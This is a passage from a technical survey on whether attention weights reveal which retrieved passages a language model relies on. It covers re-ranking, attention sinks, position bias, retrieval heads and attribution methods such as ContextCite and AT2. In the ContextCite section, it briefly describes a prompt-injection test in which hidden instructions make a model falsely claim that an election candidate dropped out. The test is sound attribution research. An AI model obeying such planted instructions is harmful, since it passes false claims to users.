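Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024), in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, used attention to rank the passages in an ordinary prompt. The prompt holds an instruction, then the passages, then the question. They add up the attention that the question's tokens give to each passage, over all layers and heads. Then they replace the question with "N/A", add up the attention again, and subtract:

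$$S_d(q) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{\ell,h}\,\sum_{k \in q}\,\sum_{j \in d} \alpha_{kj}^{(\ell,h)} \qquad\quad R_d = S_d(q) - S_d(\text{N/A})$$

Here $\alpha_{kj}$ is the weight from token $k$ of the question to token $j$ of passage $d$. An ideal ranker would score all passages equally when there is no question, so any differences in $S_d(\text{N/A})$ must come from something other than relevance. Chen and colleagues also drop tokens, such as punctuation marks, whose corrected scores are unusually low.

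The table compares this method with RankGPT, which asks a language model to write out the passages' labels in order of relevance. The first column is the average score on eleven search datasets, where 100 means a perfect top ten. The second is the percentage of relevant passages in the top two, averaged over three datasets of questions that need more than one passage.

| Ranking method | Searches | Questions needing several passages |
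|---|---|---|
| Original retriever | 40.1 | 53.9 |
| RankGPT with Mistral 7B | 40.1 | 52.4 |
| Attention in Mistral 7B | 46.6 | 57.8 |
| RankGPT with Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 56.6 |
| Attention in Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 62.9 |

The comparison is fairer with Llama, because Mistral produced a correctly formatted ranking for only about a third of the searches. With Llama, attention scored 6.3 points higher on the questions that need several passages but only 0.5 points higher on the searches. Chen and colleagues also report an average gain of 8.4 points on the searches, but that average gives larger datasets more weight.

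The method can find passages that share few words with the question. In one test, the task was to find evidence about the false claim that Krzysztof Kieslowski directed *Night of the Living Dead*. RankGPT and a word-matching method both ranked a passage about one of Kieslowski's films first. Attention ranked the passage on *Night of the Living Dead* first, and the tokens naming its real director, George A. Romero, scored highly. This passage contradicts the claim, so a high score indicates that a passage is relevant to a claim, not that it supports it.

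Passages still draw some attention just because they share words with the query. On DBPedia-Entity, a dataset where many irrelevant passages repeat words from the query, attention in Llama scored 35.3 and RankGPT scored 41.4. Tian, Mo and colleagues (2026) try to correct for this in *ReAttn* by counting attention less when it falls on words that appear both in the query and in many of the candidate passages.

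Longer passages may also have an advantage. If every token has the same score, a passage of 200 tokens gets twice the weight of a passage of 100. Chen and colleagues argue that their sums do not favour long passages, because each question token's weights add up to 1, but that does not prevent this difference. Subtracting the "N/A" scores removes this part of the advantage, since the longer passage gets twice the weight in those scores too.

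How well the method works depends heavily on which weights it adds up. The table shows the Llama version's results on four of the datasets when Chen and colleagues left out parts of the method.

| Version | Two search datasets | Two datasets needing several passages |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 57.1 | 64.3 |
| Without the "N/A" correction | 50.0 | 58.2 |
| Using only the question's last token | 46.3 | 47.2 |
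| Without either | 40.5 | 45.7 |

Izacard and Grave had found much smaller differences. When they took the maximum over tokens, layers or heads instead of the average, the rate at which an answer appeared in the top five passages changed by at most 3.5 points. Fusion-in-Decoder may be less sensitive to this choice because no information passes between its passages before the decoder attends to them.

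In *Attention Weights as an Indicator*, Jin, Song and colleagues (2026) examined several factors in RAG systems, including how the weights are combined, the quality and position of the documents, and the type of token that receives the weight. They then used attention to rank, place and filter documents without any training, and this outperformed their baselines. Position and token type are the main concern for P4, and Chen and colleagues' "N/A" scores show both effects. With no question to answer, Llama and Mistral still gave extra attention to passages at the beginning and end of the prompt, and to titles, names and punctuation within them.

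### Attention sinks

The largest share of the weight often goes to an attention sink, usually the first token, rather than to any passage. That token is normally a start-of-text marker with no meaning of its own. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) measured attention over 256 texts of 4,096 tokens and found that, in every layer except the bottom two, the last token often gave more than half of its attention to the first. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model that gave the first token 46.7 per cent of its attention on average, and 83 per cent in one layer.

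A sink takes up weight that softmax would otherwise have to give to the passages. If the prompt about Australia's capital begins with a sink that always scores 3, and passages A, B and C have their usual scores of 2, 1 and 0, the sink gets 0.64 of the weight and the passages get 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If all three passages are about rainfall and score 0, the sink gets 0.87 and each passage gets 0.04, so the head takes in very little from passages that don't match the question.

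A chart that leaves out the sink and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1 hides this. It would show 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 in the first case and 0.33 for each passage in the second, as if the head had drawn on the rainfall passages just as heavily.

Experiments suggest that softmax contributes to attention sinks. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which converts each score to a weight separately, so the weights need not add up to a fixed total. Sinks did not appear in models of up to a billion parameters. With softmax, they appeared even in small models that were trained for long enough on enough data. The paper found that a sink mostly stores surplus attention and may add nothing through its value vector. This agrees with the short value vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found for BERT's separator tokens.

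The sink is usually the first token, which softmax alone doesn't explain. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes this to the first token's position. Every later token can attend to it, but it takes in nothing from any other token, so it is a stable place to put spare weight. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they keep the tokens' vectors from mixing too much across many layers. They found that the depth of the model and the length of its training texts affect the strength of the sinks.

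A more recent view is that sinks carry some information. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink encodes information about the whole input and affects what the model writes. If that also holds for text-only models, some of the prompt's influence on the answer may pass through a token that most attention charts leave out.

The weight on a sink can indicate how relevant the rest of the context is, even if the sink's own content is uninformative. In *AttnComp*, Luo, Cao and Luo (2025) gave a language model questions with four kinds of context: the 20 documents a retriever ranked highest, those ranked 41 to 60, those ranked 81 to 100, and 20 random documents. The weight on the first token grew as the context became less relevant. This matches the pattern in the rainfall example and gives P4 some support, because the documents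 together got less weight when their content was less useful.

But the shift was incomplete, because some documents still received a lot of attention when all of them were irrelevant. Luo and colleagues therefore added an attention layer after the first 13 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it to put its weight on relevant documents if there were any, and otherwise on the instruction at the start of the prompt. Their system keeps documents in order of weight, highest first, until they and the instruction together account for 95 per cent of the total, and discards the rest.

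The answering model was then 1.9 points more accurate than with all 100 documents, although its input was about one-seventeenth as long. The weight on the instruction also helped predict errors, since answers tended to be less accurate when that weight was higher.

This is a good result for filtering, but it doesn't show that the model uses each document it keeps. Suppose the instruction has a weight of 0.10 and passages A, B and C have 0.56, 0.30 and 0.04. The system keeps A and B, bringing the total to 0.96, and discards C. It correctly removes the passage about rainfall but keeps the one that names Sydney. The training labels have a similar limit. Luo and colleagues labelled a document as relevant if an untrained version of the system kept it each time the documents were reordered. They accepted the labels if a language model could answer correctly from the kept documents. A set can pass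 this check even if it includes documents the answer didn't need.

### Position in the prompt

How the weight is divided among the passages can depend largely on their order. *Attention Instruction* (2024) shows that when a model was given three documents, one of which held the answer, the second always got less attention than the others, wherever the answer was. If the same happened with the three passages about Australia, the one that names Canberra would get less weight than the other two whenever the retriever listed it second.

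In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that language models retrieve information less reliably from the middle of a long prompt than from either end, a problem known as "lost in the middle". In *Found in the Middle* (2024), Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues found that attention weights over a series of passages form a U shape, higher at both ends regardless of relevance. When they corrected the attention for position, performance on RAG tasks improved by up to 15 percentage points over earlier methods, so this bias seems to cause at least some of the errors.

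*Attention Basin*, by Yi, Ling and colleagues, found the U shape again, with models giving more attention to the first and last items in a list of retrieved documents. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues that the transformer's design makes this bias inevitable. Its calculations show that the middle of a text has the least effect on the output even before any training, and in the first 100 steps of a training run the dip got deeper relative to the end. But 100 steps is a tiny part of training, and the paper leaves measurements on models such as Llama 3 to later work, so it is better evidence about where the bias comes from than about how much of it remains in a finished model.

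Tests of recent models show that the bias depends heavily on the surrounding text. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) compared nine models' accuracy with the target problem in the middle of the prompt and at the end. Four of the models were newer releases from the same developers. When the filler consisted of questions with worked solutions, three of those four stayed within 6 points of their end-position accuracy at 64,000 tokens. When the filler had only questions, all four still did worse in the middle. The five older models had lost 22 to 94 points with that filler in prompts of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens.

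The effect of position also varies in other studies. On *MGAL* (2026), a test of long documents in several languages, accuracy was lowest in the middle for tasks about words and paragraphs, but most models did best in the middle when they filled in a missing sentence. *Lost but Not Only in the Middle* tested four models on RAG and found that the weak positions depended on the number of documents and the type of distractor, and were not always in the middle. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which position made little difference in practical RAG systems, where misleading passages can occupy the favoured positions as easily as helpful ones.

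Most of these studies measure accuracy, which is only indirect evidence about attention. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that a model may still use information in the middle of a prompt even if it does so with difficulty, so deleting the middle can remove the answer. The safest conclusion for P4 is that no fixed correction for position will suit every model and prompt.

### Subtracting the bias

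Researchers therefore estimate the bias for each model or prompt. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) describes how Hsieh and colleagues put a dummy passage in each position in turn and record how much attention it gets. The dummy's content stays the same, so differences in attention between positions measure the bias. Chen and colleagues' method needs only one extra run, because it replaces the question and leaves the passages where they are.

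Suppose a head adds 2 to the score of the first passage in a prompt, nothing to the second and 1.5 to the third, and the retriever lists the passages as C, A, B. With the real question, the scores are 2 for C, 2 for A and 2.5 for B. With an empty question, the content adds nothing, so the scores are 2 for C, 0 for A and 1.5 for B. Subtracting these from the first set leaves 0 for C, 2 for A and 1 for B.

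| Passage, in prompt order | Weight with the question | Weight with an empty question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (rainfall) | 0.27 | 0.57 | −0.30 |
| A (Canberra) | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| B (Sydney) | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

B ranks first by raw weight, and A ties with the rainfall passage. Ranking by the differences gives the order A, B, C, which matches how well each passage's content fits the question.

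Subtraction doesn't always work. If the retriever lists the passages as A, C, B, the weights with the question are 0.81, 0.01 and 0.18, and the differences are 0.23, −0.06 and −0.17. C, the rainfall passage, now ranks above B. B loses more weight to A than C does because its position gave it more to begin with. Dividing by the empty-question weights gives the right order for both prompts, because adding to a score multiplies the weight. With real models neither method is exact, since the weights come from many heads with different biases.

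*Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much correcting for position bias can achieve. Attention sorting measures the attention each document gets as the model begins its answer, moves the documents with the most attention to the end of the prompt, and runs the model again. These steps can be repeated several times. An automated research system designed and ran the experiments on two 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, using prompts of about 166 documents, one of which held the answer.

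One of the models strongly favoured the end of the prompt. It answered 35.8 per cent of questions correctly without sorting, 47.2 per cent after one sort and 70.7 per cent after five. Dividing the weights to correct for position, then sorting once, gave 55.8 per cent. The correction closed 37 per cent of the gap between one sort and five, but this figure may overstate its benefit because the researchers chose its settings using the test questions.

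Correcting the weights also changes what they describe. In the first prompt above, the head actually gave B 0.45 of its weight, and its output leaned towards "Sydney". The corrected figures rank A first because they show how the head would have weighted the passages without the position bias. They are a better measure of relevance than the raw weights but a worse record of what the head passed on to the rest of the model.

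### Relevant passages that the answer does not reflect

Attention weights can identify a relevant fact even when the model's output states that the fact is missing. Zhang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Reveals More Than Tokens*, hid short statements in long texts and asked questions that required combining two of them. For example, finding Quinn's age required combining the statement that Nancy is 92 with the statement that Quinn is 77 years younger than Nancy. In a typical failure, the model's written reasoning included the statement about Quinn but then described Nancy's age as unknown, although the first few tokens of the output had given substantial attention to both statements.

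Zhang and colleagues took the ten statements with the most attention, left out any that nearly every token attended to, and added the rest to the prompt again. In texts of 32,000 tokens, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 14 to 57 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B from 70 to 81 per cent. The statements with the most attention evidently included facts that the models needed but had not used properly.

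The size of the gain is partly due to the test. The statements were labelled as hidden messages and probably stood out from the text around them. Across all text lengths, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 47 to 74 per cent with attention from its own reasoning, but it also reached 65 per cent with attention from random tokens. On HotpotQA, where the facts come from ordinary Wikipedia articles, the average result for three models hardly changed. Even so, a model could put a high weight on Nancy's age and still give an answer that didn't use it.

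Other internal signals may be better indicators of the state of the evidence. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) gave 16 language models questions with five documents each. The documents contained one answer, no answer, or two contradictory answers, and the researchers had replaced real names with invented ones so that the models could not rely on memory. They then trained simple classifiers, which they call routers, to predict which of the three cases applied from the model's internal state before it answered.

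In almost all the models, the best router used the hidden state, which is the vector for the prompt's last token at a given layer. Routers that used the output of the feed-forward part came next, and those that used attention came last. The best router for each model was right between 69 and 91 per cent of the time, compared with a third for guessing.

The comparison was uneven because the attention router had only seven summary figures per layer, such as the share of the top document and how evenly the weights were spread, while a hidden state contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. A router with access to every head might do better. But there is also a reason to expect attention to do worse at this task. Two passages might each get 0.45 of the weight because both name Canberra, or because one names Canberra and the other Sydney. The weights are the same in both cases, but the value vectors,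 which feed into the hidden state, differ.

The other model that Tang and colleagues tested is the clearest example of a model giving high attention to the right document but failing to use it. With the documents in their original order, the model answered 72.8 per cent of questions correctly, even though its attention ranked the document with the answer, on average, about one place from the top out of 166. Even if all the ranking errors occurred on questions that the model got wrong, the right document would have been only about four places from the top on average for those questions. Moving the documents with the most attention to the end raised accuracy to 94.8 per cent, so the model could use the right document once it was in a better place.

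A document can rank this high with very little weight, because the weights spread out as the number of documents grows. If the right document scores 1 in one head and the other 165 score 0, it ranks first with only 1.6 per cent of the weight. The head's output depends on how much weight each document gets, not just on which gets the most. Looking at the attention can therefore work well for finding the relevant passage among 166, but testing whether the answer depended on that passage would still require removing or changing it and running the model again.

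## Which attention heads show what the model used

Rerunning a model without each passage takes time, whereas the attention weights already exist once the model has answered. To use them, a reader has to combine the weights from many heads into one number per passage. In Llama 3 8B, each of the 1,024 heads assigns its own weights, which are usually averaged. Premise P5 is that one number per passage can summarize the weights from all the heads.

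Experiments that switch attention heads off show that the heads do different jobs, which weakens the case for averaging their weights. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews these experiments. In one from 2019, heads that gave large weights to neighbouring words were among the least important to the model, while heads with lower average weights were essential for rare words. A plain average counts the large weights of the unimportant heads in full.

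### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that fetch information from a long text. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a sentence (the needle) in unrelated text and asks a question about it. As the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if two things hold. The token the head attends to most must lie in the needle, and it must be the same token that the model is writing. The head's retrieval score is

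$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens the head copied. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens.

In models from four families, only 3 to 6 per cent of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head. Between 45 and 73 per cent scored zero. Fine-tuned versions of a model had nearly the same retrieval heads as the original. The pattern differed between families, so a developer has to find the heads again for each one.

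Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5 per cent of the total, brought every model's needle score below 50 out of 100. Masking 50 random heads lowered the scores much less. In one example, the needle was a sentence about the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco, which was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. With some retrieval heads masked, the model mentioned the sandwich but left out the park. With all of them masked, it still wrote fluently but recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead.

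Masking the same heads lowered the F1 score of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model by up to 23.1 per cent on questions about recent news articles. Masking them made little difference on exam and mathematics questions when the model answered directly, presumably because it answered from memory, but it substantially hurt the model's performance when the model wrote out its reasoning first.

This is strong evidence that a small group of heads retrieves most of the information from the prompt, so an average over all heads mostly reflects heads that do something else. It is weaker evidence that a retrieval head's weights show what the model used for a particular answer. Masking measures a head's effect over many questions, and a head that is essential on average may still attend to one passage while other heads supply the answer from another.

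Masking can also understate a head's importance. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two heads do the same job, removing either one alone changes little, even though removing both changes a lot. Deleting a passage can likewise understate its importance if another passage duplicates it.

### Heads that retrieve without copying

The retrieval score counts only copying, but many answers paraphrase a passage or draw inferences from it. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead scored each head by its attention from the question's tokens to the documents that held the evidence. They needed only 70 questions from LongMemEval, which tests how well chat assistants remember long conversations.

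In Llama 3.1 8B, only 8 of their top 32 heads were also in the top 32 by copying. Masking their 32 heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the 32 copying heads caused a much smaller decline, even though those heads had been selected on needle tests.

The choice of heads also affects how well attention ranks passages. Chen and colleagues' re-ranking method, described in the previous section, adds up the attention from all heads. Zhang and colleagues used only 16 heads in the smaller models and 32 in a 70-billion-parameter one, and kept the "N/A" correction. The table shows the percentage of the LongMemEval evidence that each version ranked in its top ten, and its average score on eleven search datasets.

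| Model and heads | Evidence in the top ten | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all heads | 85.3 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 16 selected heads | 91.8 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, all heads | 58.2 | 47.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 32 selected heads | 88.3 | 50.1 |

Using every head rather than only the selected ones lowered the score by about one point in searches with the smaller model and by 30 points in finding evidence in long conversations with the larger one. The selection used questions from LongMemEval itself, which may explain some of the larger gains there.

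Both ways of choosing heads look only at where a head attends. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, added what the head contributes. In their example, a text connects a character called Yuki with the Eiffel Tower, and the model has to answer "Yuki". One head gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 but adds almost nothing to the logit for "Yuki". Another gives it only 0.08 and adds 1.3. Their measure for source token $j$ is

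$$\phi_j = \alpha_j\,(u_y \cdot f_j)$$

where $f_j$ is the token's transformed value and $u_y$ is the vector the model uses to compute the logit of the answer token $y$. They add up $\phi_j$ over the needle and subtract the average for a stretch of the same length elsewhere in the text. This corrects for differences between value vectors, the subject of P2, while choosing the heads.

They tested the choice of heads on NoLiMa, a set of questions whose answers a model has to infer from the needle's meaning. The table shows the overlap between Qwen3-8B's answers and the correct ones, from 0 to 1. To disable a head, they replaced its query with an average one, so that the head no longer responded to the question.

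| Heads disabled | Overlap with correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| 50 heads that copy most | 0.292 |
| 50 heads that attend most to the needle, relative to other text | 0.148 |
| 50 heads that contribute most to the answer from the needle | 0.000 |

Disabling random heads left the overlap between 0.358 and 0.402. The heads that contributed most were also specific to reading, since disabling them did not affect arithmetic or questions the model could answer from memory. But choosing heads by contribution did not always work better than choosing them by attention alone. The two methods were about equal in two of the six models, and in Gemma 3 27B, disabling the 20 heads that attended most reduced the overlap further (to 0.118) than disabling the 20 that contributed most (to 0.369).

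Gema and colleagues also ranked heads by activation patching. In Qwen3-8B, only two heads were in the top ten of both rankings. They conclude that their heads matter as a group but not necessarily individually. Identifying the group therefore does not show which head's weights to trust when the heads attend to different passages.

*The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (2025) divides heads more broadly, into those that work on the prompt and those that draw on the model's memory. Within the first group, some heads specialise in the instructions and others in retrieving information. The paper uses these heads to locate the source of an answer in the prompt and reports promising early results.

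### Measuring influence with random deletions

To find out whether any combination of heads shows what a model used, researchers need a measure of influence to compare it with. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, obtain one by deleting random parts of the prompt. They divide the retrieved text into sources, usually sentences, and delete about half of them at random. They then record the probability $p$ that the model still gives to its original answer. After repeating this at least 32 times, they fit a linear formula:

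$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if source $i$ was kept and 0 if it was deleted, $b$ is a constant, and $w_i$ is the source's score. The left-hand side converts probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, to a scale without limits, so a sum can match them. The fitting method pushes the scores of unimportant sources to zero, which works because an answer usually depends on only a few sources. In one example, 32 deletions were enough to score a 98-sentence text about Antarctica, in which two sentences accounted for most of the answer.

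Random deletion handles duplicates better than deleting one item at a time. In the earlier example, a model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.5 from memory and 0.9 with one or both copies of passage A. On the stretched scale these are 0 and 2.2. If all four combinations are equally common, an ordinary linear fit gives each copy a score of 1.1, half of what one copy adds on its own, while deleting one copy at a time gives both a score of zero. But the formula adds the effects together, so it predicts 0.63 with neither copy and 0.94 with both, instead of 0.5 and 0.9. Yuan and colleagues also saw scores shrink when they ran ContextCite on documents that repeated a fact.

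A source can score highly here without supporting the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in the context telling the model to give a particular response, such as saying that a candidate had dropped out of an election. When the attack worked, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95 per cent of the time.

They evaluated ContextCite and simpler methods with two scores. The first is the drop in the log-probability of the answer $y$ when they remove the $k$ sources that a method ranks highest:

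$$\text{drop}_k = \log p(y \mid \text{all sources}) - \log p(y \mid \text{all except the top } k)$$

A larger drop means that the sources the method found are more influential. The second, the linear datamodeling score, tests the whole set of scores. It is the rank correlation, across many random deletions of sources, between the summed scores of the sources that remain and the actual probabilities of the answer.

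One of the simpler methods was average attention, which adds up the weights on a source's tokens and averages them over every head and layer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on summaries of news articles and on two sets of questions about Wikipedia. It came close to ContextCite with Llama 3 8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. P5 was therefore nearly true for Llama 3 8B and clearly false for Phi-3-mini, a difference that a reader could not have detected from the weights alone.

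### Learning a coefficient for each head

If averaging fails because it treats all heads alike, a natural remedy is to learn how much each one should count. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, do this with a method called AT2. It gives source $i$ the score

$$\tau_i = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_{i,h}$$

Here $a_{i,h}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to the source, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the tokens of the answer. The coefficient $\theta_h$ sets how much that head counts, and the sum covers all heads in all layers. With equal coefficients, this ranks sources exactly as average attention does.

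AT2 learns the coefficients from deletions:

1. Take 2,000 prompts together with the answers the model gave.
2. For each answer, make 32 random deletions, dropping each source with a probability of one half, and record the probability of the answer each time.
3. Add up the scores $\tau_i$ of the sources that remain after each deletion.
4. Starting from equal coefficients, adjust them until these totals correlate as closely as possible with the recorded probabilities, on the same stretched scale as in ContextCite.

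This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but it only has to be done once. Scoring a new answer then requires no deletions and takes less than half as long as a single run of the model.

Suppose a model has only two heads and answers "Canberra" to the question about Australia's capital. Head 1 attends to passages that match the question, and head 2 attends mainly to the end of the prompt, where passage B is. Training on other questions has given head 1 a coefficient of 5 and head 2 a coefficient of −1.

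| | A (Canberra) | B (Sydney) | C (rainfall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in head 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Weight in head 2 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Plain average | 0.325 | 0.400 | 0.125 |
| AT2 score | 2.95 | −0.20 | 0.05 |

The plain average ranks B first, and AT2 ranks A first. Suppose the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.80 with all three passages, 0.30 without A and 0.85 without B. Removing the top-ranked passage then lowers the answer's natural log-probability by 0.98 for AT2 and by −0.06 for the plain average, since removing B makes the answer more likely.

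The next table works out the rank correlation for four deletions.

| Passages that remain | Probability of "Canberra" | Total of plain averages | Total of AT2 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.85 | 0.450 | 3.00 |
| A | 0.84 | 0.325 | 2.95 |
| B and C | 0.30 | 0.525 | −0.15 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.400 | −0.20 |

The AT2 totals are in the same order as the probabilities, so their rank correlation is 1. For the plain averages it is 0.

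Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using 400 examples from each of four datasets of news summaries and questions. They removed the top five sources and measured the drop. AT2 did better than average attention and a gradient method on both scores. It did about as well as fitting a new linear formula to each answer using many deletions, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention again did poorly.

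In one example, Phi-3.5-mini listed the distances of three field goals in an American football game. A head in layer 19 attended strongly to the three numbers in the match report, while average attention was highest on a seemingly arbitrary token. The most useful heads, those with the largest coefficients, were in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread across the whole network in Llama 3.1 8B.

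These results support a weaker version of P5. One number per passage can predict influence well if each head has the right coefficient. But the coefficients come from tens of thousands of deletions, and a chart of attention weights doesn't contain them. AT2 is better understood as a fast estimate of the effects of deletion than as evidence that attention weights alone show what the model used.

### Where learned coefficients can fail

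AT2 gives a head the same coefficient for every passage, so it cannot account for the passages' values. If head 1 attended equally to A and B, it would add the same amount to both scores, even though A pushes the model towards "Canberra" and B towards "Sydney".

The problem is worse because a model computes its attention weights before it selects a token, so the weights reflect all the candidate tokens. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a model assigns "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, and probably attends to text relevant to both. If an answer is a single token, AT2 gives each passage the same score whichever token the model selects. Deletion can distinguish the two cases, because removing B makes "Sydney" less likely and "Canberra" more likely.

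The coefficients also describe a model's average behaviour, so they can be badly wrong on a few examples even when they do well across hundreds. Still, training them on general instructions worked about as well as training them on the kind of task being tested, which is reassuring for ordinary questions and news articles.

Such errors seem likely on unusual prompts. Wu and colleagues found that only 12 heads in Llama 2 7B retrieved information in every context they tried, while weaker retrieval heads became active for particular texts or words. Inference also depends on different heads than copying does. If most of the training answers repeat words from the prompt, AT2 could learn a small coefficient for a head that is crucial for inference. Prompts with contradictory passages or hidden instructions may depend on yet other heads.

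A developer can check a single case by removing the passage with the highest score and running the model again. This takes one extra run instead of the 32 or more that ContextCite needs. If the answer hardly changes, either the score was wrong or another passage compensated for the missing one.

### Citations read from attention

Other researchers use attention to produce citations, and they usually evaluate these by whether the source supports the statement, not whether it influenced the model. Reading citations from attention avoids some of the problems with asking a model to write them. A written citation depends partly on heads that affect the citation marker itself. Van Dort and Heuss found a late head, in layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B, that favours the marker over a full stop. When they weakened the components that citing depended on, 9 of 13 unwarranted citations disappeared.

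*Reading Citations from Attention*, an anonymous conference submission, uses a single attention head to cite sources for a model's answers. To choose the head, it finds the source sentence closest in meaning to each clause of a model's answers. It picks the head whose attention most reliably peaks on that sentence and stays spread out when no sentence matches. The model then answers as usual, and the system cites the sentences that receive most of this head's attention.

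GPT-4o judged how fully the citations supported each statement and how many citations were relevant. The method's combined score, out of 100, ranged from 82.7 to 86.4 across four models. LongCite-8B, a model trained to write citations, scored 72.0 with its written citations and 86.4 with those read from its attention. Averaging the ten best heads instead of using one lowered another model's score from 82.7 to 81.2. The paper's limitations section discusses an unrelated method for merging models, which is a reason for some caution about its figures.

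Even if the figures are right, they don't establish influence. The method picks its head by similarity of meaning, GPT-4o judges whether the cited passages support the answer, and neither step removes a passage to see how the output changes. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.99 with passage A and 0.98 without it. If A supports the answer, citing it would earn full marks, although removing it lowers the log-probability by only 0.01. A careful fact-checker who had never seen the model could also earn full marks. Also, no choice of heads can cover the whole process. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) attributes unsupported citations to poor coordination between attention, which reads the context, and the feed-forward layers, which recall stored knowledge.

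*Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) measured both support and influence. Its basic method averages the attention of all the heads in one layer just above the middle of the model. For each answer token, it keeps the two prompt tokens with the most attention, then combines these for the whole phrase.

This method has trouble with phrases whose meaning depends on later words. In "The company earned one million dollars and two million dollars in 2012 and 2013, respectively", the model writes "one" before it writes the year. Ding and colleagues therefore parse the sentence and add the attention from related words, including "earned" and "2012".

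Ding and colleagues compared their methods with two others. One matches the model's internal vectors for the answer and the documents. The other, CCI, is a saliency method that uses gradients to trace each chosen token of the answer back to the documents. The table shows results for Qwen2 7B on QuoteSum, a set of questions with several passages each, where people labelled the passage that supports each phrase of the answer. To measure influence, they removed the passage that each method selected and calculated how much the phrase's log-probability fell.

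| Method | Agreement with labels | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Random passage | not reported | 0.81 |
| Attention | 79.4% | 4.08 |
| Similarity of internal vectors | 80.4% | 5.85 |
| Saliency (CCI) | 71.3% | 5.70 |
| Attention with grammar | 93.3% | 6.17 |
| Passage with the largest drop | not reported | 6.41 |

Plain attention matched the labels more often than saliency did, but the passages it selected had less influence. It also scored almost the same as the internal vectors on support but well below them on influence. The two columns cover different answers, since the labels apply to answers in the dataset and the drops to answers that Qwen2 wrote. Even so, the methods rank differently enough to show that a support score is a poor substitute for a test of influence.

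Attention with grammar did best on both, and nearly matched an exhaustive search for the most influential passage. It was also faster than saliency, taking 54 milliseconds per phrase against about 2,900. This is the strongest result for attention in the study, but Ding and colleagues measured the drop only for words that another test had already identified as dependent on the documents. The result therefore doesn't cover anything the model wrote from memory.

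They also used one model's attention to explain another model's answers. For the answers that Qwen2 wrote, passages chosen with Llama 2's attention produced a drop of 6.18, compared with 6.17 for Qwen2's own. Llama 2's attention weights cannot record how Qwen2 reached those answers, because they played no part in producing them. They evidently work because the passage that best matches an answer is usually the one the answer depended on. That passage is especially easy to find in these datasets, where most answers repeat the documents' wording. When a model can answer without the documents, the same method could select a matching passage that the model did not need.

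## Conflicting passages and the model's own memory

A model whose parameters already store the capital of Australia can answer without passages A, B and C. The stored fact has no position in the prompt, so it gets no attention weight. The weights on the prompt add up to 1 whether the answer comes from the passages, the parameters or both. This matters most when the passages conflict with the stored fact, because the passages can then have all the weight while the answer contradicts them. Such conflicts test P3, the premise that different weights would have given a different answer. They also bear on P1, the premise that items affect the answer only through the weighted sum.

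### Splitting an answer's logit

Researchers can compare the two sources by splitting the answer's logit into parts. Since each part of a layer adds its result to the vector it received, the model's final vector is a sum. Let $x_0$ be the vector that the last token starts with, $a_\ell$ what the attention part of layer $\ell$ adds, and $m_\ell$ what its feed-forward part adds. The logit of a token $y$ is then

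$$z_y = u_y \cdot x_0 + \sum_\ell u_y \cdot a_\ell + \sum_\ell u_y \cdot m_\ell$$

where $u_y$ is the vector the model uses to compute that logit. The formula leaves out a final normalisation, which rescales the whole sum.

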